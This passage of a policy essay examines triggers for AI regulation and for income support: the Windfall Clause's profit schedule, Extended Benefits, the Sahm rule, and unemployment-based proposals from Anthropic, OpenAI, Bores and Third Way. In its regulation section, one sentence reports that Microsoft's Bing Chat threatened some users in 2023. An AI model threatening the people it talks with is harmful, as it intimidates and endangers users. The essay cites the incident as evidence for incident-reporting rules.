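Anthropic initially preferred transparency rules, and in 2025 it supported laws in California and New York that required developers to disclose information. Amodei defends this approach on the grounds that later rules could then target risks that had become clear. He says the company's own voluntary safety framework showed the danger of writing detailed rules too soon. By his rough estimate, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are left out. A statute is also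 harder to revise than a company's framework.

Although he now wants binding tests, he makes the same argument for waiting before going further. He thinks AI systems may need much harsher rules if they come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, but he doesn't want to adopt those rules today, before the evidence supports them.

More than a year earlier, Casper and colleagues had answered the general argument for waiting. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they think weak evidence is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. If the threshold for registration is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

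Without such rules, governments depend on what companies choose to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it, according to Casper and colleagues. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more proof. In February 2025, they found that the United States had only one of their 15 recommended process measures in place, a government AI safety institute, while the European Union had nine. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares waiting to regulate AI to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

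Amodei and these critics agree more than they may seem to, because transparency laws are process rules. They differ mainly over how much to require, and Amodei runs a company that would have to comply. On substantive rules, a capability threshold avoids part of the disagreement, because legislators can pass the limit before the evidence arrives. That should also appeal to Amodei, who worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind AI's progress.

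### Committing, building and paying

A government must decide separately when to commit to income support in law, when to build the payment system, and when to pay. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the law takes 24 months to pass and the payment system takes another 12 to build. These figures are also invented. The rest of the example is unchanged, with unemployment rising at the slower speed.

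| Finished before the trigger fires | Payments start | Unemployment by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 70 | 21.7% |
| Law | Month 46 | 14.5% |
| Law and payment system | Month 34 | 10.9% |

An indicator can't start the commitment automatically until a law makes it a trigger. A legislature that waits for high unemployment before passing that law is acting late, and if Drago and Laine are right, workers may by then have less influence over the result. A sunset clause also suits a safety rule better than a promise of income, because recipients would have to win the same vote again, possibly from a weaker position.

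Even a permanent law may not guarantee that gains are shared. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, also by Huang and Manning, warns that a company with windfall profits might overturn, evade or ignore a legal commitment to share them. A payment system with millions of registered recipients would probably be harder to abolish than a clause that nobody had yet used.

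The state of existing systems is another reason to build early. Anthropic notes that many American states run unemployment insurance on old systems that were overwhelmed by pandemic claims and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Worldwide, only 52% of people have any social protection. Governments would need ways to check identities, send money and collect new taxes. They could schedule this work without waiting for any indicator, and the new systems would be useful in an ordinary recession. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine likewise say governments should prepare for a world in which many people have no economic value to employers, even if that world never arrives.

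A lagging indicator is suitable only for the decision to pay. If the law has passed and the system is ready, the delay in the example falls to three months, which back pay can mostly cover. The later figures also help a government choose what to pay. Anthropic proposes withdrawing the temporary support if jobs return, and gradually replacing payments based on people's old wages with a common minimum if they don't. A government can't determine which of these it needs by testing an AI model.

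## Triggers based on company profits: the Windfall Clause

Profits are a natural indicator for a policy of sharing AI's gains, since they show that gains exist and who has them. The best-known proposal that uses them is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues developed at Oxford. AI companies would sign a binding contract now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, so no legislature would have to act. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, on which O'Keefe listed an OpenAI address.

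O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without a breakthrough in AI that transformed the economy. They use a rough threshold of annual profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product (the sum of all countries' GDP), because a firm's accounts can't show whether its profits meet that definition. An AI company could transform the economy without earning that much, in which case the clause would not be triggered.

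### The schedule of payments

The rate rises with profits, as in an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar figures in the last column are based on current world output of very roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of those profits given away | Profits in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
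| 0.1–1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| 10–100% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. A firm whose profits equaled 2% of gross world product would earn $2.4 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion, or a little over 10% of its profits. That would be enough to pay about 14 million people the $1,500 a month from the earlier example. Shared equally among everyone in the world, it would come to about $30 each per year.

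The 1% bracket raises little money, and a typical large American company already gives away about that share of its profits. The bracket is meant to get the company used to paying and to make the recipients set up a way to distribute the money while the sums are small. A company that has already made several payments would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

No company is near the 20% bracket. In 2018, Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. Technology companies have grown since then, and Alphabet, Google's parent, reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, just over 0.1% even after tax. Its profits would have to be roughly nine times as large to reach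 1%.

The specialist AI developers are much further from the 1% threshold. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI's. Even if all of that had been profit, Anthropic would have owed nothing. Its revenue would have to grow about 25 times to equal the threshold, and its profits would presumably take longer.

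### Why the threshold is relative and the promise early

A fixed threshold of $1 trillion would become easier to reach as prices rose and the economy grew. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the threshold to world output so that it continues to apply only to firms that are huge relative to the rest of the economy. But this can delay the trigger if AI speeds up growth. If AI doubled world output, the 1% threshold would rise from $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and a firm whose profits had also doubled would be no closer to it.

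The main reason to sign early is that the promise costs the firm little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, and the 1% chance reduces the expected cost to $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

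If the same payments were five years away and the chance of owing them were 20%, the expected cost by the same method would be about $576 billion, almost 900 times as much. A board that would sign in the first case would probably refuse in the second.

An early promise is also easier to defend under company law. Directors have to act in the company's interest, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require corporate donations to be reasonable. Giving away hundreds of billions of dollars might fail that test if a court considered only the final amount. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead consider the expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but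 that didn't make the original decision improper.

Without a contract, profit-sharing depends on the company's goodwill and on the recipient accepting the money. Union Minière, a Belgian mining company in the Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

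### When the clause would fire

A model's new ability can't raise the developer's profits until the developer sells the model or uses it to make something else it can sell. A profit trigger would therefore also have been too late for the safeguard in the month-by-month example.

Measurement adds a further delay. Under the illustrative schedule, the payment depends on the company's annual accounts and on an estimate of gross world product from a body such as the World Bank. The accounts come out a few months after the year ends, and the World Bank usually publishes its estimate around the middle of the next year. So the company might not know what it owed on January's profits until about 18 months later.

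Reinvestment could postpone payment for much longer. Suppose one developer dominates the market and sells $3 trillion of AI services a year, equal to 2.5% of gross world product. Running the models for customers costs $600 billion. The developer spends another $2.3 trillion on research and on renting computing power to train the next models. Its profits are $100 billion, and it owes nothing. If it cut the research and training in half, its profits would jump to $1.25 trillion and cross the 1% threshold. (Buying chips and buildings would reduce its profits more slowly than renting, because accountants spread the cost over several years.)

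O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms will make pointless investments to keep their profits down. The schedule partly protects against this, because a firm always keeps at least half of any extra profit and so has little reason to waste it. The developer in this example, however, is investing to stay ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues want to leave room for that, since a clause that left signatories too little to invest would help their competitors. The money isn't necessarily lost, because the investment may produce larger profits later. But people who had lost their jobs would be waiting while the developer became more powerful.

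The gains could also go to other companies or to customers. Suppose five rival developers each make $300 billion. Each would owe 1% of the $180 billion above the first bracket, for a total of $9 billion. A single company with the same combined profits of $1.5 trillion would owe $70.8 billion, nearly eight times as much. Fiercer competition could push prices down until none of the developers owed anything. Customers would then get cheap AI, chip makers might earn more than the developers, and workers could lose just as many jobs. If the chip makers had not signed, the clause would not cover their profits.

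Competition of this kind would ease concerns about a single dominant firm. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a narrow set of unlikely futures in which one or a few firms capture the gains, and they say other policies should deal with the rest. As a trigger for income support, however, the clause would miss any large rise in unemployment that didn't make a signatory extraordinarily profitable.

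The lower brackets would give some warning if profits became concentrated. To go from 0.1% to 1% of the world economy, a company's profits must grow tenfold relative to it. If their share tripled each year, this would take about two years, which might be enough time to set up the distribution of a much larger sum. O'Keefe and colleagues think profits are unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. That seems reasonable for a company growing through sales, but a company that stopped reinvesting could make that jump in a year, as the dominant developer shows.

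*The Windfall Clause* also considers using the company's market value as the indicator. A company would find its market value harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but it might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### Enforcing the promise

A signatory that owed serious money would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. A company that owed $250.8 billion a year would have annual profits of $2.4 trillion, about as much as Canada's annual output. It could rationally spend almost the full amount it owed each year on lawyers and lobbyists to avoid paying. The people who wrote the clause would have had far less to spend, because a windfall seemed remote then. If the drafting cost $10 million, the company could spend about 25,000 times as much in a year.

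Courts have little experience with cases this unequal. In the "McLibel" case, which began in 1990, McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet and reportedly spent several million dollars. The activists had about £30,000 over ten years, so McDonald's spent at most hundreds of times as much. The activists lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the imbalance had denied them a fair trial.

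Money has diminishing returns in court, however. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars may not do much against a clearly written contract. Its opponents might be rich too, since AI that produced a windfall would probably enlarge the whole economy. Governments expecting a share would also have a reason to help enforce the clause. The contract could name a few recipients in advance, because billions of separate claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and that the recipients get access to any AI that might help the company win in court.

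*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law lacks satisfactory remedies if a developer breaks its promise. The post belonged to a planned series on how the clause would fare in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

These replies all depend on courts and governments staying strong enough to enforce a contract against the company. A government that strong could also tax the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and don't intend the clause to replace them. The clause's clearest advantage over a tax is that it could send money abroad. A tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collected it, but people in other countries might also lose work to AI.

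### Who would control the money

Some critics object that the clause might give executives more power. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) points out that a chief executive who owns 10% of a company is normally entitled to only 10% of its profits. If the company had to give half its profits to good causes chosen by the chief executive, that person would keep 5% of the profits and direct another 50%. Many technology executives have strong political views and might value control over such a fund almost as much as personal wealth.

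This matters for safety because the clause was partly meant to make companies less desperate to win a race to build advanced AI. If the winner had to share its profits, coming second would be less bad. But if the winning executive controlled the donations, the losers' rival would have an enormous fund to spend on causes they might oppose. The losers' pensions and shares would also gain less from the winner's success. They might then race harder and take less care over safety.

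The example of giving away half of profits exaggerates the effect under the illustrative schedule. Even with profits at 10% of gross world product, the company would give away only 18% of them. With profits at 2% of gross world product, the chief executive would keep about 9% of them and direct another 10.5%. That total of 19.5% is still nearly twice the original 10%, so the objection holds, though the effect is smaller.

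A fairly simple solution to this problem is to take the choice of recipients away from the executives. The post suggests fixing the beneficiaries in advance, for example by paying everyone in the world an equal amount in cash. If every developer named the same beneficiaries, executives would have less reason to fear a rival's victory. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch designs in which the money goes to separate institutions, which would need safeguards against improper influence. Oversight by the company's board would probably be weaker protection, since founders often have extra voting rights or boards full of friends.

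### Investment and competitors that do not sign

The clause could also make useful investments unprofitable. Suppose a project returns 20% a year before tax. A corporate tax rate of 25% would reduce the return to 15%. If the company also had to give away half of the profit, and couldn't deduct the donation from its tax, the return would fall to 5%, which is too low for most risky projects. At the clause's 20% rate, the return would be 11%. The objection is much stronger for the top bracket of 50%, which a company would reach only by earning more than $12 trillion a year.

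O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are too unlikely to contribute much to a company's present value, so promising part of them should hardly affect its decisions today. That is a good answer for a company far from the threshold, but not for one close to it, whose managers would expect to pay on every successful project. For that case, they argue that sharing the gains would by then matter more than encouraging further innovation, and that the public has paid for much of the research and education behind AI. Someone who thought that faster growth would eventually make everyone richer would reject this.

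Competitors that refuse to sign could offer investors a larger share of future profits, so the clause might push money towards the companies least interested in sharing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting signatories pay in shares and issue new shares with a prior claim on the windfall, so that new investors would not bear the cost. But a growing company may issue new shares many times. If the clause covered only the original shares, and these shrank to a fifth of the company, the payment in the 2% example would fall from about $251 billion to $50 billion. A company could even issue shares to escape the clause. Fully protecting new investors would therefore leave very little to give away.

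The companies that sign may also be the ones least likely to earn a windfall, because a promise costs least to a company that doesn't expect to have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing is evidence against a windfall in the near future. They hope that companies with a serious chance of one would also sign, to improve relations with staff, customers and governments. A company might also prefer the clause to the heavy taxes or expropriation it could otherwise face. But if only some developers signed, the clause would take effect only if one of them earned the windfall.

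### What has become of the idea

According to the reference entry *Windfall Clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea and the Centre for the Governance of AI then developed it. It continued to attract interest after the 2020 report. *Democratising AI* (2023) treated it as a middle-ground way to share AI profits when taxes might not be enough. But no leading developer is known to have adopted it. In 2023, the post about chief executives said its author knew of no company that had made a similar promise and backed it with a legally binding trust.

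From 2019 until it restructured in 2025, OpenAI had a related rule that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The cap depended on each investor's return rather than the company's size relative to the world economy.

Developers have since preferred to promise shares or money on their own terms. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), but this personal pledge doesn't bind the company. OpenAI's controlling foundation has promised $1 billion in grants (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). OpenAI has also proposed a public fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies.

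The closest thing to a corporate windfall commitment in 2026 came from Anthropic in October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, the first 5% would be worth about $48 billion on paper. Anthropic would not yet owe anything under the Windfall Clause's schedule.

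The fund therefore avoids the long wait for profits, but Anthropic keeps much more control than a Windfall Clause with independent recipients would allow. Anthropic will own the fund outright, later additions are optional, and it has not yet said who will receive the money. A worker who lost a job to AI would have no claim on the fund, however valuable Anthropic became. Anthropic says this structure lets it pay people directly as well as donate to charities. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote two critics of the plan. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf described the announcement as "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

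## Triggers based on unemployment, wages and growth

Workers can lose their jobs to AI long before any developer earns a windfall, so most plans for income support tie their triggers to the labour market. The United States has had a trigger of this kind for more than fifty years, and it has rarely worked as intended.

### Extended Benefits

Regular unemployment insurance pays for up to 26 weeks in most states. Extended Benefits adds up to 20 more under certain conditions. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019) describes these conditions, which use two unemployment rates. The total unemployment rate is the familiar one, which covers everyone who is out of work and looking for a job. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers.

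| Extra weeks | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Insured rate of at least 5%, and at least 1.2 times its average in the same period of the last two years | Mandatory |
| 13 | Insured rate of at least 6% | Optional for states |
| 13 | Total rate of at least 6.5%, and at least 1.1 times its lowest level in the same period of the last two years | Optional for states |
| 7 more | Total rate of at least 8%, and at least 1.1 times its lowest level in the same period of the last two years | Optional for states |

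The mandatory trigger has become hard to reach because so few unemployed people receive benefits. In 2018, only 28% did. At that share, a state with 10% unemployment would have an insured rate of about 3%. Even if 40% received benefits, the insured rate would be about 4.4%, still below the threshold. The share also varies by state. Among people unemployed briefly enough to qualify, 63.4% received benefits in New Jersey and 10.8% in North Carolina, so similar layoffs could trigger extra weeks of benefits in one state but not the other.

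The optional triggers based on the total unemployment rate work better, but states have little reason to adopt them because they pay half the cost of Extended Benefits. Outside 2009–13, when the federal government paid the full cost, no more than 11 states ever had these triggers.

Comparing the unemployment rate with earlier years can end extra weeks of benefits in a long slump while unemployment is still high. If a state's rate rose to 10% and stayed there, within two years it would have to reach 11% for the extra weeks to continue. Congress had to lengthen the comparison to three years during the Great Recession. Congress was also slow to create emergency programmes, and those of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended.

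Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese recommend that the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits and drop the comparison with earlier years. They would add weeks at 9% and 10% unemployment, for a maximum of 73 including regular benefits, and make it easier to qualify for regular benefits. They would also raise everyone's weekly benefit by $50 as soon as a state qualified. Extra weeks help only people who have used up their first 26, so the $50 would reach people sooner. Between 2007 and 2009, annual spending on unemployment insurance rose by $98 billion, and about half of the increase came from ordinary claims, which need no trigger.

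In the slower version of the month-by-month example, suppose every state followed the national figure and had adopted the optional triggers. The three-month average would pass 6.5% at month 21, and the agency would publish that figure at month 22. Someone who lost a job at month 12 would have run out of regular benefits at month 18.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed a trigger that responds to a rise in unemployment instead of a high level. It fires when

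three-month average unemployment rate − its lowest value in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed the rule in 2019 as a way to start payments, though it became famous as a way to detect recessions. Every adult would receive the same amount, plus half as much for each dependent child. The total would be 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $700 per adult in today's economy. If unemployment rose by at least 2 points over the following year, a second, equal payment would follow. Later payments would shrink as unemployment fell. For example, if unemployment had been 5% before the recession, peaked at 10% and come down to 9%, that year's payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds, of the first.

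On the data available at the time, Sahm's rule would have fired, on average, within three months of the start of the last six recessions before 2019. In the Great Recession it would have fired in April 2008, whereas the national unemployment rate didn't reach the 6.5% used by Extended Benefits until that October. In the month-by-month example, the rule would fire on the figure for month 15. With the example's three-month delay, the money would arrive in month 18, when unemployment would be 6.1%. Under a 10% threshold, it would arrive 16 months later.

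Sahm wanted the government to build the payment system in advance. The tax authority had estimated it needed 60 days to program its computers for the 2008 payments, and it couldn't send money during peak tax season. About 17% of the 20 million people on Social Security or veterans' benefits were eligible for those payments but never got them, mostly because they didn't file tax returns. Sahm also suggested a softer version in which Congress would settle the details beforehand and the trigger would only start a vote.

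Congress has adopted neither version. Reason published an article welcoming this, because the federal government already had $35 trillion of debt. The rule also fired in the summer of 2024, when, as Sahm herself pointed out, immigration had raised the number of people looking for work faster than employers could hire them. She explained that the rule doesn't distinguish a growing supply of workers from a falling demand for them (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 the rule could make the opposite error and miss a fall in demand, because the labour force is shrinking.

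Automatic triggers may work no better than decisions by Congress. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, simulated 18 designs for automatically extending benefits, using American data from 2001 to 2015. Adding a Sahm trigger never directed the extra weeks of benefits to weaker labour markets on average, because the trigger fires while unemployment is still low. For the same total cost, the emergency extensions that Congress passed reached weaker labour markets than any automatic design.

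That is a serious point against automatic triggers, but early triggers are bound to fail this standard because they are meant to act before the labour market is at its worst. Congress also let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. The recessions in the simulation unfolded over a year or more. If AI raised unemployment faster, legislators would have less time to act.

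Chodorow-Reich and colleagues think the biggest political obstacle to making emergency extensions automatic is an accounting rule. The Congressional Budget Office compares a bill's cost with spending under current law, which includes no future emergency extensions, so an automatic programme looks expensive. It would cost almost nothing more than Congress has usually ended up spending.

### The proposals for AI

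Anthropic's framework is the most detailed of the AI proposals. Anthropic assigns these measures to its three levels of unemployment:

| Unemployment | Measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts; wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one; easier occupational licensing; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff; training grants; job-matching systems |
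| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with one automatic trigger for all states; aid for the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or can't find a first job; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Unemployment insurance that lengthens automatically as conditions worsen; larger wage insurance; monthly payments for more people; public spending on work such as care and teaching; possibly new taxes and a basic income |

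Anthropic thinks the measures in the 5% row make sense in almost any scenario, and unemployment is already below 5%, so that level isn't really a threshold. The 10% level is one, but it is high. In the Great Recession, unemployment first reached 10% in October 2009, 22 months after the recession began and 18 months after Sahm's rule would have fired. Anthropic suggests reforming the trigger for Extended Benefits, but it lists that reform among the measures for 10% unemployment. The reform would have to come much sooner to be useful.

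The top level refers to the historical peak in unemployment but gives no number. The peak could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933, and legislators would have to choose one. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate particular policies at that level, and offers the taxes and the basic income only as candidates for research. It also advises governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but doesn't give a threshold for any of them.

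In April 2026, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposed repairing existing programmes, then adding cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". The extra support would be temporary. OpenAI did not define the thresholds. It called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and by June it had received more than 400 responses. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the ideas as cover for avoiding regulation.

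Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's main AI safety law, proposed an "AI Dividend" the same month while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his description of it as an insurance policy that pays "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers." Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three triggers:

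- a sustained decline in labour force participation
- wage compression in affected sectors
- a rapid rise in productivity due to AI without matching job growth

Any one of these triggers would start direct payments, along with spending on retraining and public oversight of AI. The money would come from a tax on commercial AI use, warrants on shares in AI companies, and ending tax rules that favour buying AI over hiring people. Bores says the triggers would respond to real conditions rather than political discretion, but he gives no numbers. "Wage compression" is also ambiguous, because economists usually use it to mean a narrowing gap between high and low pay, whereas Bores seems to mean that pay is being held down.

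In *AI Disruption Plan*, written for the centrist think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) proposed a national unemployment insurance system with a guaranteed minimum benefit. Support would expand automatically "when layoffs spike", but they don't say how large the spike must be. They would also give wage insurance to older workers who had to take a worse-paid job because of AI. Higher taxes on investment income would help pay for the plan, including one change that they estimate would raise $40 billion a year.

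OpenAI, Bores and Third Way all leave their trigger thresholds blank. That is normal for a campaign proposal or a policy memo, and it makes agreement easier. It also postpones the hardest bargaining, which will begin once somebody proposes a number. If a legislature passed a trigger law but left an agency to set the threshold during a crisis, it would lose most of the benefit of deciding early.

### Whether AI has to be the cause

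OpenAI's thresholds concern disruption caused by AI, Bores's third trigger concerns productivity gains caused by AI, and Third Way's wage insurance covers pay cuts caused by AI. In each case, somebody would have to establish that AI was the cause.

SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, divided workers into five groups by how exposed their occupations are to AI. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 in the least exposed. A law could use the difference between these two increases as its indicator, which would filter out a recession that hit both groups equally. That difference is now slightly below zero. But if programmers who lost their jobs to AI took warehouse jobs, they would compete with other workers there and raise unemployment among the less exposed. The difference would then understate AI's effect and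 might stay small even if the effect were large.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own analysis of occupations, but warned that this doesn't prove AI is having no effect. The first changes could be in hiring, entry-level jobs or wages. Young people's difficulties also have other causes. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) notes that summer hiring of teenagers slowed sharply even in sectors that AI has barely touched. It also says that employers outside the technology industry used talk of AI to justify layoffs, which makes companies' explanations poor evidence.

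The United States has tried a test of cause before, in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-lapsed programme that helped workers who could show they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI for suggesting aid for "industry-specific displacement", arguing that this would bring back the old programme's restrictive rules and keep people from getting help.

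The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a broader case for ordinary unemployment insurance, which pays people whether or not AI caused their job loss, because nobody knows which jobs AI will affect. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiologists are now in greater demand than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have wasted money. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state, though it needs repair.

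This seems right for the payment itself. The pandemic's job losses showed that the cause matters more for measures that restrict AI, such as the rules to slow displacement that Anthropic would support at 10% unemployment. A legislature could reasonably use the plain unemployment rate to start payments and ask for evidence that AI is the cause before it restricted or taxed anything.

### Who is missing from the averages

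November's fall in the labour force, which lowered the unemployment rate, was part of a decline of a million people over the year to November 2026, according to Rainey. If all of them had kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would have been about 4.6% instead of 4.0%, in a labour force of about 170 million. This exaggerates the hidden unemployment, because many of them probably retired or left the country. Sahm considered the problem in 2019 and concluded that changes in the unemployment rate were still a remarkably reliable signal, at least at the start of recessions. Her evidence came from recessions in which most people expected to find work again. More people might stop looking for work if they believed AI had ended their occupation.

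Bores's participation trigger would catch people who stop looking for work, but it could also fire for reasons unrelated to AI. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives the participation rate as 61.8%, down 0.1 percentage points in a month. An ageing population lowers that rate every year because retired people count as out of the labour force. Limiting the measure to people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of retirement's effect, but it would also exclude many of the young workers whose jobs have been disappearing.

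His productivity trigger has a similar weakness. Job growth has averaged only 71,000 a month in 2026, which looks like the "without matching job growth" half of the condition. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Pay has also lagged behind prices, with hourly wages up 3% in a year and inflation at 3.7%. All of Bores's indicators have arguably moved towards the levels that would trigger his dividend, though few economists see large job losses from AI. Because he hasn't specified those levels, we can't tell whether the dividend would already be paying out.

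Average wages can even rise when AI reduces the number of jobs. Suppose a firm has five junior staff on $20 an hour and five senior staff on $40, for an average of $30. If AI lets the firm manage with two juniors, the average rises to $34.29, although nobody has had a raise. A trigger based on a fall in average pay would miss the lost jobs. Following the same workers over time would avoid the problem for people who keep their jobs, but it would not cover people who were never hired.

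Several of these triggers could miss young people who are never hired. The official unemployment rate includes them if they are looking for a job. The insured rate doesn't, because people without enough previous earnings can't claim unemployment insurance, so they don't count toward the mandatory trigger for Extended Benefits and wouldn't receive those benefits. Third Way's layoff trigger would miss them too. Reduced hiring explained most of the decline in the Stanford payroll study, and Pringle (2026) described a similar national pattern in January, with hiring down and no jump in unemployment. New claims for unemployment insurance are reported weekly, however, so a trigger based on layoffs could be the fastest of the four if firms began dismissing people in large numbers.

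Of the four plans, only Anthropic's specifically promises payments to people who have looked for a first job and not found one. The payments would start when unemployment reaches about 10%. Equitable Growth, a think tank, also counts new and returning workers among the people who need support while they look for a job.

Large job losses in a single occupation also have little effect on national figures. If half the workers in an occupation of 1.7 million people, about 1% of the labour force, lost their jobs and found no other work, national unemployment would rise by only half a point, from 4.0% to 4.5%. That would just meet the Sahm rule if it happened within a year. To reach 10%, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work.

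A separate trigger for each occupation would detect such a collapse, but figures for smaller groups are noisier. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found this when they applied the Sahm rule to individual states. Six months after the national rule fired, a state's unemployment had risen by at least another percentage point in about half the cases and had fallen in none. When a state's own figures set off the rule, its unemployment often stayed level or fell afterwards. Some of these false alarms came from errors in the first estimates, which statisticians later corrected. The monthly survey would include even fewer people in most occupations than in most states.

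### Whether larger safety nets keep people out of work

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and the former US senator Phil Gramm oppose the whole approach, arguing that earlier programmes did little for workers changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. They argue that new technology makes a country richer because people leave old jobs for more valuable work, and that the gain is larger when people move faster. They warn that a bigger safety net could leave millions of workers idle.

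The evidence on unemployment insurance partly supports them. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese describe a study they wrote with another economist, which used errors in the first estimates of state unemployment. Some states gave longer benefits only because of an error, so the researchers could compare them with similar states that didn't. One extra month of benefits changed the unemployment rate by no more than 0.04 percentage points in either direction. However, *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, which used five decades of data, found that extensions raised unemployment substantially when benefits were short and had very little effect when benefits were already long, as in the Great Recession.

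The studies that Anthropic cites in favour of longer benefits come from the Great Recession and the pandemic, which weakens the case for early triggers. A trigger that fired at 5% unemployment would extend benefits from the ordinary 26 weeks, and extensions from that starting point seem to discourage work more. The resulting unemployment could then help keep the trigger on.

Other kinds of support avoid some of this. Sahm's payments go to everyone, so nobody loses them by taking a job. Wage insurance pays only people who have found work. Anthropic cites American evidence that it increases employment, although studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. A legislature that took Solon and Gramm's concern seriously could start these kinds of support earlier and reserve long extensions of unemployment benefits for a deeper slump.

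Speed also increases the risk of fraud. AEI, a free-market think tank, objects to Senator Ron Wyden's plan to revive the pandemic programme for workers whom regular insurance doesn't cover. AEI says 36% of that programme's payments were improper, and that it and other temporary federal programmes lost more than $200 billion in total. The freelancers and new workers in this group are also the hardest to check because they may have no employer to confirm their claims, which is another reason to build the system early.

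### A recession or a lasting change

Solon and Gramm's argument depends on there being better jobs for people to move into. Horwitz and Moller expect there will be, because electricity, computers and the internet all caused disruption without permanent mass unemployment. Readers who replied to The Argument's article instead imagined AI that could do every job for less than it costs to feed and house a person. Six months of benefits in return for weekly job applications would then be useless. One reader pointed out that unemployment insurance without the time limit, the job search and the requirement of a previous job would be a basic income.

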